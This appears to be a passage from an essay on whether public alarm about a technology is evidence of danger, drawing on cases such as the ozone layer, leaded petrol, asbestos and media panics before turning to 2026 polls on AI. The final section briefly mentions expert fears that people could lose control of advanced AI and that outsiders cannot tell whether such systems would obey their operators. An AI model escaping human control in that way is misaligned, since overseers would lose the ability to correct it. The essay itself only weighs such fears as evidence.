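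Evidence from other countries gives less support to Huntington's view that alarm about decline helps prevent it. British writers in the early 1960s were at least as alarmed as the Americans he described, yet Britain kept falling behind its neighbours for two decades. France kept losing ground to Germany after a book about French decline became a bestseller in 2003. Perhaps, as Huntington believed, alarm helps only countries whose politics and markets allow them to respond. If so, openness and competition may matter more than alarm.

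His theory also can't explain why the rivals failed. The Soviet economy stagnated mainly because of its own system, and Japan's decline followed the bursting of its own share and property bubble. Predictions that either country would overtake the United States would probably have been wrong even if no American had worried about them.

### The year-2000 computer bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest and expiry dates. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance that the bug would cause a global recession at 70%. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

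The Y2K fault was real. American intelligence agencies lost the use of some spy satellites for several days. In Sheffield, in northern England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages for months and gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Engineers had missed these systems or repaired them badly, so the failures give some idea of what would have happened if other systems had not been repaired.

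The best evidence that people overreacted to Y2K is that those who did little to prepare also had few serious problems. *The Y2K Scare*, by the Australian economist John Quiggin, points out that this was true of countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which started late or spent much less, and of the many small firms that waited to see what broke.

However, these countries and firms still benefited from other people's repairs. They used operating systems, banking software and equipment that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere, and some of them depended less on computers. Their experience shows that the last part of the spending achieved little, but not what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. In that case, many large organisations would probably have had trouble with bills, wages and records at the same time. Programmers could have fixed most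 of these faults within days or weeks, so the predicted global disaster was unlikely even then.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Expert concern was fading when the damage appeared. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2% to 4%. A year later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol and later agreed to phase them out.

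The disaster did not happen. The harm the response prevented is much easier to estimate than in the case of the computer bug, because it depends mostly on chemistry. Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. At that point, fair-skinned people in a city like Washington would have burned after about five minutes in the summer sun.

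The 3% figure may be too high. Americans had begun to give up spray cans containing CFCs even before the government banned most of them in 1978, and manufacturers might have found substitutes anyway. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so slower growth would mainly have delayed the damage. The evidence is also stronger than for most averted disasters. Scientists had already measured the ozone hole and used aircraft to find high levels of reactive chlorine where the ozone was disappearing. After countries cut CFC production, chlorine levels peaked and began to fall, as the theory predicted.

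### Life satisfaction, uprisings and elections

Mood can also change politics. It can be a good predictor of elections and protests even when people are wrong about the economy, because unhappy people who vote or protest help cause the outcome being forecast. Their mood has little effect on GDP if they keep shopping.

Gallup asks people to rate their present and future lives from 0 to 10, and counts those with high scores for both as "thriving". The share of Egyptians who were thriving fell from 29% in 2005 to about 11% in 2010, while output per person grew by about a fifth after inflation. In Tunisia the share fell from 24% to 14% between 2008 and 2010, and the economy also kept growing. Protests began in Tunisia in December 2010, and by mid-February 2011 both countries' presidents had lost power.

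People in these countries may have judged their own circumstances correctly. *Unhappy Development* (2018), by Efstratia Arampatzi and her colleagues, links the region's falling life satisfaction to poor living standards, a lack of good jobs and the need for connections to get ahead, none of which GDP measures directly.

Two countries chosen because they had revolutions are weak evidence for a general rule. A later study of more than 100 countries, *Subjective Well-Being and Peaceful Uprisings* (2020), found that non-violent uprisings were more likely where well-being had declined, but violent ones were not. But most declines do not lead to an uprising. In India, average life satisfaction fell by more than a point between the late 2000s and 2016–18, one of the largest drops in the world, but voters re-elected the government in 2019 with a larger majority.

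In *Happiness and Voting* (2020), George Ward studied four decades of elections in 15 European countries and found that national life satisfaction explained governing parties' vote share better than economic growth, unemployment or inflation did. In an earlier version of the paper, a one-standard-deviation change in life satisfaction went with a swing of about 8.5 percentage points in that share, compared with about 4.5 for growth.

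Voters also seem to punish governments for unhappiness that has nothing to do with policy. In *Happy Voters* (2017), Federica Liberini and her colleagues followed the same British people over many years and found that those whose husband or wife had died became less likely to support the governing party.

In 2024, the American economy grew by 2.8%, but consumer sentiment was well below its long-run average, and the president's party lost the White House. The *Financial Times* found that governing parties lost vote share in every developed country that held a national election that year. Governments tend to lose votes while in office anyway, so a forecaster deserves more credit for predicting the size of a loss than for predicting the loss itself.

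## Past alarm and calm about new technologies

Technologies should give a cleaner test of public foresight than economies or elections do. Unhappy voters can bring down a government, but whether a technology is dangerous doesn't depend on how people feel about it. Fear can still lead people to remove a danger in time, as it did with the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

People debating technology often fail to distinguish between public alarm, specialist warnings and precautionary action. Public alarm is fear among many ordinary people. Specialist warnings come from scientists, doctors or engineers who know the field. Precautionary action is a government's response to a suspected danger before the evidence is conclusive, such as banning a product or requiring a label.

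Public alarm, expert alarm and government action can each occur without the others. In 1976, American officials tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu because influenza experts urged them to, not because of public fear. After 1998, many British parents refused the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella because they feared it caused autism, although most specialists thought it safe and the government kept recommending it. Governments' mistakes therefore can't be used as a record of the public's mistakes.

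### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most thorough review of false alarms is about governments. In 2001 the EU's European Environment Agency published 14 case studies of dangers that authorities had ignored for too long. It had also asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but received no suitable ones. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), was written to fill this gap. It draws on an earlier paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

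They worked in four steps:

1. They searched books, journals and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of works, several of them by critics of regulation.
2. For each case, they established what regulators had done, when and why.
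3. They compared the original fear with current science, relying first on international reviews, then on national ones, and on individual studies only if there were no reviews.
4. They accepted a case as a false positive only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

Only four of the 88 passed. The table counts the cases in each category of their list.

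| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | The evidence shows a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised the alarm but no authority acted | MMR vaccine |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at only one of several hazards | Nuclear power |
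| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Authorities acted against a risk that did not exist | Saccharin |

The four false positives were:

- **Swine flu.** In January 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one of them died. It resembled the virus of 1918, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came.
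- **Saccharin.** From 1977 the United States required a warning label on this sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism does not seem to operate in humans.
- **Food irradiation.** American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and were slow to approve other uses. Later reviews found that irradiated food was safe to eat.
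- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the crop again. The disease returned but did far less damage.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that unnecessary precaution is rare and that fear of it should not stop governments from acting. They even defend some of the four mistakes. Officials in 1976 could not have known that the swine flu virus would disappear, and an epidemic like that of 1918 would have killed vast numbers of people. This defence of the swine flu decision is fair, because a decision can be reasonable and still turn out to have been unnecessary.

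### Why four out of 88 is not an error rate

The first difficulty is that uncertain cases count against the critics of regulation, because a restriction on a harmless product is not a false positive until scientists are fairly sure that the product is harmless. That can take decades. If we leave out the 32 unresolved cases and the three categories that don't settle the question, 28 real risks and four false positives remain, so one in eight of these alarms was false. Some unresolved cases have moved towards an answer. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, although most governments had done little to restrict the phones.

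Some of the 28 "real" risks are doubtful as well. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the researchers called highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, sometimes by treating a statistical association as proof of cause or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as fact. Their list includes the contamination of Sydney's water supply in 1998, when the authorities told residents to boil their tap water. No rise in illness followed, which may mean that the tests were wrong or that boiling worked. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently but are confident that false positives would remain few.

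The bigger problem for judging public mood is that false alarms don't count as false positives if no government acted on them. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so the parents who refused it were wrong, and their refusal left children unprotected against measles. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, disappeared from the American market in 1983 after lawsuits over birth defects, and later research cleared it. Both cases are classed as unregulated alarms, but so are real dangers such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious pelvic infections. The 11 cases in that category are therefore a mix of public mistakes and successes.

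Two of the four false positives, the influenza virus and the maize disease, were not technologies. Even where the public feared a technology, that fear may not explain what happened to it. Hansen and Tickner point out that by late 1975 American electricity companies had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished nuclear reactors, largely because of high costs and weak demand. Critics blame public alarm after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island for ending the construction of new nuclear power stations there.

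The most basic limit is how the cases were selected. Many came from a group of works that includes the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which looked specifically for false alarms. A list of alleged false alarms should contain more false alarms than a random sample would, so the low count of them is more striking. But the critics also listed global warming and the ozone hole. Their list partly reflects which regulations they disliked, so it is not a sample of alarms in general.

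### Thirty-one alarms from the newspapers

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample, 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. Edward Lawless had collected them in the 1970s without knowing how most of them would end. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* mentions some of them, including asbestos, thalidomide, X-rays, the contraceptive pill and the storage of radioactive waste. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid.

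Mazur's verdicts give a false-alarm share of 42%, compared with the 5% that Hansen and Tickner found. Mazur judged every alarm, including uncertain cases, whether or not a government had acted.

His most useful finding for telling the two kinds apart is that warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen groups. Neither the amount of news coverage nor hard work by journalists or campaigners to publicise a warning made it more or less likely to be true. Coverage is the closest measure of public mood in his study, so among hazards that had already reached the news, greater public alarm was not evidence of greater danger.

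Warnings were also more likely to be true if they came when people were not already worried about other threats. In a separate article, Mazur describes how by the 1980s many Americans had become so afraid of chemicals and radiation that commentators spoke of "chemophobia". In such a climate, a new warning can spread with less evidence. But there are important exceptions, such as Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Its 1962 warning about DDT and other pesticides came soon after two other scares, and Carson was not working at a research institution, but DDT did seriously harm birds.

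Even Mazur's study can't provide a hit rate or false alarm rate for technologies, because both require a count of the technologies, harmful and harmless, that frightened nobody. His 18 true and 13 false alarms would fit either of these two imaginary histories:

| | Harmful technologies | Harmless technologies | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 20 | 1,000 | 90% | 1.3% | 69 |
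| History B | 100 | 200 | 18% | 6.5% | 2.8 |

Public alarm about a new technology is very strong evidence of danger if the public has noticed nearly every past danger and stayed calm about nearly everything else, but only modest evidence if it has missed most dangers. Nobody has counted the cases in which the public stayed calm, so we don't know which of these histories is closer to the truth.

### Leaded petrol

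Some technologies that caused little public alarm were disasters. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted an additive to stop fuel from igniting too early in its more powerful engines. It chose a lead compound, although the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* notes that alcohol had much the same effect.

The first specialist warning about leaded petrol came before most drivers had heard of it. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect near the ground in busy streets. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that he had no experimental data.

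Leaded petrol caused public alarm in October 1924, when five workers at a plant in New Jersey died after days of hallucinations and paranoia. Newspapers wrote about "mad gas" and printed pictures of workers in straitjackets. New York banned the fuel. At a conference in May 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. The manufacturer suspended sales.

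For a few months, the public, many specialists and some authorities took the danger of leaded petrol seriously. Then a government committee spent seven months examining 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. The committee warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful and asked for further research, but the Public Health Service never did any. Sales resumed in 1926, and industry funded all the research on the additive for the next forty years. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl lead gas history*, puts leaded fuel's share of American petrol at 90% between 1930 and 1976.

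Specialists' reassurances in those decades depended heavily on the work of one toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the manufacturers funded. Kehoe found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in farmers from a remote Mexican village. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural and therefore harmless. But the workers breathed the air of the same factory, and the farmers were also contaminated. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson pointed out that common lead levels were not necessarily natural or safe, and argued that levels in modern people were hundreds of times higher than before industrialization.

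American regulators ordered a reduction in the lead in petrol in 1973, half a century after the first warning. Public alarm was one reason. Another was that General Motors had announced in 1970 that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters, which are destroyed by lead. In 1979 Herbert Needleman, later a co-author of the history cited here, published a study of lead in the baby teeth of more than 2,000 children and linked higher levels to an IQ loss of about 5 points. He was a leading opponent of the industry, so his judgements of its motives call for some caution. But the drop in exposure supports his side of the argument. Between 1976 and 1980, the use of lead in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

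Lead did great harm. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that a survey from 1976 to 1980 found more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 99.8% of young American children. American health authorities now intervene at 3.5. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2 to 3 points each. That figure includes the effects of lead from paint and pipes, and it depends on earlier studies of how lead affects IQ, so it is less precise than it looks. Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged american mental health* (2024) reports that the researchers later linked lead to worse mental health and found that Generation X had the greatest exposure.

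### Asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1930 a government study of 363 asbestos workers found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them, and Parliament approved dust rules the following year. The rules covered parts of the asbestos industry but not the builders, shipyard workers and others who used asbestos products.

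By 1960, researchers had linked asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Some mesothelioma patients had never worked with asbestos but had lived near a mine. British newspapers began covering the subject in the mid-1960s, but asbestos use kept growing until the early 1970s. The public became more alarmed in 1982, when a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman dying of mesothelioma after working briefly in an asbestos factory as a teenager.

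| | Leaded petrol, United States | Asbestos, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist warning | 1922 | 1898 |
| Public awareness | Briefly in 1924–25, then from the 1960s | From the mid-1960s, more widely after 1982 |
| First lasting national limits | 1973 | 1931, for some factories only |
| Ban | 1996, for road vehicles | 1985 for blue and brown asbestos, 1999 for white |
| Measured harm | Lower IQ across several generations | About 5,000 deaths a year in recent years |

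Asbestos now kills about three times as many people in Britain as road accidents do. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually takes at least thirty years to develop, so most of these people breathed in the dust while the public was calm about it.

In both cases, alarm rose when people could see victims, not when exposure was greatest. The workers in straitjackets frightened newspaper readers in 1924, but a slight loss of intelligence in millions of children caused no such alarm, because no parent could have noticed it. The cases show that public calm is weak evidence of safety when the harm is slow and invisible. Specialist calm is not much better if nobody independent has investigated. These two cases can't show how often calm is mistaken, since the agency chose them because authorities had ignored the warnings.

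### Recurring panics over new media

New entertainment for children has produced the opposite pattern, with more alarm than the evidence justified. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, starts with radio. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Few parents today would worry about children listening to too many radio plays.

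The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) that comics led children into crime. The US Senate held hearings that year, and publishers adopted a strict code of self-censorship to avoid regulation. The historian Carol Tilley later examined Wertham's notes and found that he had changed and combined his young patients' statements to strengthen his case.

Violent video games became the main worry in the 1990s, especially after the shooting at Columbine High School in 1999. Researchers still disagree about whether the games make players slightly more aggressive in everyday life. A large effect on serious violence is hard to reconcile with the long fall in American violent crime since 1991, while games became far more common and realistic. Many other things affect crime, so the fall doesn't rule out a small effect.

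Orben thinks these episodes repeat in four stages:

1. A new technology spreads quickly among the young, and adults begin to worry.
2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they treat each technology as a new subject and have little theory to build on.
4. Before they reach firm conclusions, another technology arrives and attention moves to that.

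If she is right, alarm about a new medium is as uninformative as a recession forecast made every year, because adults would have raised it whether or not the medium was harmful. The next medium could still be worse than radio plays, but we couldn't learn that from the alarm.

Social media may be the harder case. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. As with Americans' declining trust in each other, a change that explains little of the variation can still matter, for instance if a minority of teenagers suffer badly. Orben's cycle would also predict slow, inconclusive research whether or not the harm was real.

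### Power lines

Alarm about power lines began with a specialist study. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer were two to three times as likely as other children to have lived near high-current wiring. They had not measured the magnetic fields in the homes, and when Wertheimer classified the wiring, she knew which homes were those of children with cancer. The public paid little attention until 1989, when the journalist Paul Brodeur wrote a series of articles in the *New Yorker*. Parents then campaigned against lines near schools, and some homeowners sued electricity companies.

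Better studies found a much weaker link between magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia. In 1997, a large American study that measured the fields directly in children's homes found little evidence that they raised the risk. In 2000, Anders Ahlbom and his colleagues combined nine studies covering more than 3,000 children with leukaemia. They found no increase in risk at ordinary levels of exposure, but about double the risk at the highest levels, which affected 0.8% of children.

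Nobody has found a convincing biological explanation for that link, and it may come from bias in who agreed to take part. Even if it is causal, the share of childhood leukaemia that the fields would explain is

0.008 × (2 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.008 × (2 − 1)) = 0.8%

so more than 99 in 100 cases would have other causes. A British study published in 2014 found that children born near high-voltage lines had an increased risk in the 1960s and 1970s but not in recent decades. This points away from magnetic fields, which would have had the same effect throughout.

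Hansen and Tickner put electromagnetic fields in their "jury is still out" category. That was defensible, since no study can exclude a tiny risk. But parents in 1989 feared that the fields were a common cause of cancer. If the fields contribute to cancer at all, they contribute to fewer than one case in a hundred, so the alarm was badly exaggerated even if it wasn't strictly false.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

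The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues investigated why some risks frighten people much more than others. In the late 1970s they asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Fifteen experts on risk ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, higher than the League's members, who ranked them twenty-second.

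Ignorance of the death toll only partly explains why both lay groups ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. Slovic's team also asked them how many Americans each of the 30 items would kill in an average year, and both groups gave nuclear power the lowest estimate. Their estimates for a disastrous year were about a hundred times higher.

In later work, which Slovic summarised in *Perception of Risk* (1987), people rated 81 hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether those at risk could control them. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces a large set of related ratings to a few underlying dimensions. Two stood out:

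- **Dread** is high for hazards that people feel unable to control, that could kill many at once, and whose risks fall unfairly on some people.
- **Unfamiliarity** is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to take effect.

Nuclear power scored high on dread and unfamiliarity, and bicycles scored low on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they considered it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Unfamiliarity had a weaker effect. Experts' risk rankings instead closely followed expected deaths per year.

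It is reasonable to fear a technology that kills nobody in most years but could kill thousands in one, and average annual deaths are a poor summary of that risk. People may also object more to risks that others impose on them than to those they choose. Slovic argued that experts should take these concerns seriously instead of trying to correct them. However, the degree of public dread is a poor guide to how many people a technology will kill.

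Slovic's results rest mostly on group averages, which make the pattern look more consistent than it is. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that the two dimensions explained only about a fifth of the differences between individuals. The dimensions are also better at explaining which known hazards people fear than at predicting which hazards people will notice. Lead from petrol caused little alarm for forty years because most people did not know about it. The dimensions would have predicted great alarm, since the lead was invisible, slow to take effect and impossible for a pedestrian to avoid.

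### Ten technologies compared

The table separates public mood from specialist opinion at the time. Its entries are broad judgements, and few of the early cases have polls to confirm them.

| Technology | Public mood | Specialist opinion at the time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US, 1926–1965 | Calm, after a brief alarm | Mostly reassuring, but dependent on industry research | Widespread harm to children |
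| Asbestos, Britain, 1900–1960 | Calm | Repeated warnings from inspectors and doctors | Thousands of deaths a year |
| Thalidomide, late 1950s | Calm | Mostly reassuring, with a few doubters | Severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies |
| DDT, US, 1960s | Alarmed | Divided | Serious harm to birds, less certain harm to people |
| Food irradiation, since 1981 | Wary | Mostly reassuring | No known harm to consumers |
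| Nuclear power, since 1979 | Alarmed | Mostly less worried than the public | Far fewer deaths than coal for the same electricity, but two very costly accidents |
| Power lines, 1989–1997 | Alarmed | Divided, then mostly reassuring | At most a very small risk |
| MMR vaccine, Britain, 1998–2004 | Alarmed | Overwhelmingly reassuring | No link with autism |
| Violent video games, since the 1990s | Alarmed | Divided | No good evidence of a large effect on violent crime |
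| Mobile phones, since the 1990s | Mildly worried | Mostly reassuring, with calls for caution | No link with brain cancer in the 2024 review |

These cases are hand-picked, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. All three technologies that the public was calm about turned out to be harmful, but only because harmless technologies that worried nobody, such as the ballpoint pen and the zip, were left out as uninteresting. Adding the thousands of such technologies would make public calm look far more reliable. Similarly, including more alarms about industrial poisons and fewer about children's pastimes would make the public look much better at recognising danger.

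## What alarm or calm about a technology says about its risk

Most Americans worry about artificial intelligence. Some people argue that so many are unlikely to be wrong. Others reply that every generation has feared decline and new machines, and that those fears mostly did not come true. Each side relies on premises it seldom states.

### Two arguments, premise by premise

The argument from alarm goes like this:

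1. Many people are alarmed about a technology.
2. They have information about how dangerous it is.
3. They form their views independently, so their individual mistakes tend to cancel out.
4. People are alarmed more often when a technology is dangerous than when it is safe.
5. So the technology is probably dangerous.

The argument from false alarms starts from history:

1. People have always feared decline and new technologies.
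2. They have nearly always been wrong.
3. The current alarm is like the earlier ones.
4. So we can ignore it.

If alarm is more common around dangerous technologies, then alarm about a technology is evidence that it is dangerous, but the danger may still be improbable. Warnings that are wrong most of the time can also have some value, as with economists' early recession forecasts, so a poor record isn't enough reason to dismiss them.

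### An invented example

Suppose inventors introduce 1,000 technologies, and 100 turn out to be seriously harmful. The public is alarmed by 80% of the harmful ones and 50% of the other 900.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are alarmed | 80 | 450 | 530 | 15% |
| People are calm | 20 | 450 | 470 | 4% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Before anyone reacts, a technology has an estimated 10% chance of being harmful. The estimate rises to about 15% if people are alarmed and falls to about 4% if they are calm. People are alarmed by 80% of harmful technologies and 50% of harmless ones, so by Bayes' rule, alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 1.6, from 10:90 to 16:90.

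Both sides could quote this table. Of the 530 alarms, 450 (about 85%) are false, but the technologies that alarm people are still three and a half times as likely to be harmful as the ones that don't.

Public alarm can change a decision if it raises the estimated chance that a technology will cause harm from 10% to 15%. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent $8 billion of damage is worth buying when the chance of harm is above 12.5%, so the alarm would justify it. If the measure would prevent $100 billion of damage, it is worth buying at any chance above 1%, so a government should buy it even when the public is calm.

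The answer depends heavily on how often harmless technologies cause alarm. The next table keeps the 10% starting chance and changes only the public's reactions:

| Harmful technologies that cause alarm | Harmless technologies that cause alarm | Chance of harm after alarm | Chance of harm after calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 80% | 50% | 15% | 4% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | 7% | 14% |

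When alarm is equally common in both groups, the chance stays at 10% whether people are alarmed or calm. That would happen if adults worried about every new medium their children took up. The bottom row shows a worse case, in which the public overlooks slow, invisible poisons such as lead and panics about harmless novelties. Alarm would then be weak evidence that a technology is safe.

### Do the premises hold for AI?

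People know something about the uses of AI they encounter. A teacher may notice that pupils are handing in essays they didn't write, and an illustrator knows whether commissions have stopped coming in. But few people outside the AI companies and the organisations that test their systems can observe whether a more advanced system would obey its operators.

Many worried people have little experience with even current AI. YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. The figure was 62% among those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. Inexperience may cause some of this worry, but people who already dislike AI are less likely to try it.

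The premise of independence is weaker. When *Silent Spring* came out, most readers got the warning about pesticides from one author, and warnings about AI also spread from a few prominent people. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A company's warning about its own product deserves some weight, since the makers of leaded petrol spent decades reassuring people about theirs. It may also be self-serving, because it advertises how powerful the product is and could lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Either way, members of the public who repeat the warning don't add independent evidence of risk.

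Nobody can test the fourth premise properly, because nobody has counted the past technologies that left people calm. The size of an alarm may also be of little help in judging risk, since the warnings in Mazur's study that got heavier news coverage were no more likely to be true.

The argument from false alarms is weak for technology because it depends on past fears having nearly always been wrong, and Mazur judged 18 of 31 warnings about technology valid. The premise is roughly right for complaints of moral decline and predictions that the United States would collapse.

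It is also unclear which past cases AI resembles. Someone who compares it with comics and radio plays will start with a chance of serious harm close to zero, while someone who uses Mazur's hazards will start above 50%. This choice affects the final estimate far more than a likelihood ratio of 1.6 does. Neither comparison fits well. Asbestos stayed the same while doctors studied its effects, whereas companies replace their AI models every few months. Some specialists also fear that people will lose control of AI altogether, and there is no record of that happening with any earlier technology.

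### A catastrophe that leaves no historians

History is especially unhelpful about extinction, because survivors can never record a catastrophe that killed everyone. If 1,000 civilisations each adopted ten technologies, and each technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone in its civilisation, about 349 civilisations would survive all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349). Historians in each of these could truthfully write that none of the ten warnings of extinction came true. Historians in civilisations whose technologies were safe would write the same.

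Philosophers disagree about whether the survivors can treat their own survival as evidence. Suppose a survivor began with even odds of being in the risky group or the safe one. If survival counts as evidence, the chance of being in the safe group rises to 1,000 ÷ 1,349, or 74%. If it doesn't count, because nobody could have observed anything else, the chance stays at 50%. Even at 74%, the next technology would have a 2.6% chance of killing everyone (26% × 10%), which is too high to ignore.

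If an earlier warning of extinction had been right, nobody would have survived to confirm it. This weakens the evidence against such warnings, but it provides no evidence for them. If it did, people would have to take every prophecy of doom seriously. Smaller disasters and near misses do leave records, so they are a better guide to whether a technology is becoming dangerous.

### What Americans said about AI in 2026

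*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Of those polled, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace.

Roser (2026) compares five other surveys, all with randomly recruited samples, in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published on Our World in Data. He also cites a September Quinnipiac University poll about human survival. The table gives some of the results.

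| Poll | Subject | Worried answers | Hopeful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |
| Pew, June | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac, March | Overall effect | 55% more harm | 34% more good |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, October | Effect on society | 17% extremely bad | 2% extremely good |
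| Quinnipiac, September | Threat to human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned | – |

The size of the majority depends on how the question is worded. Pew, for example, offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose. But worried people outnumber hopeful ones in all five surveys that Roser compares, so the overall mood is clear.

Five polls of the same public count as one piece of evidence about AI. Applying the ratio of 1.6 from the invented example once for each poll would multiply the odds of serious harm by more than ten and raise its probability from 10% to 54%. The ratio should be applied only once, which gives 15%, because the extra polls only make it more certain that people are worried.

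### Concern is not a probability

Roser adds the two Quinnipiac figures on human survival and concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten it. He is probably right, but only because "a risk" can mean any chance above zero. The pollsters asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A parent can be very concerned about a 1% chance that a child is seriously ill, and a fatalist may expect disaster without being concerned.

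When researchers ask for probabilities, the public looks calmer than the experts. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public put it at 35%.

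Human extinction would easily meet that threshold, so someone who gives the smaller disaster a 35% chance can't consistently give extinction by 2050 a higher one. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two polls, but it suggests that widespread concern about human survival doesn't mean most people expect extinction.

Answers to the question about pace are even harder to read as estimates of probability. People may think AI is developing too fast because they fear for their jobs, their electricity bills or their children's education. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The second worry could be justified without the first, for example if a factory replaced half its staff with machines that stayed fully under human control.

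### Is fear of AI just general pessimism?

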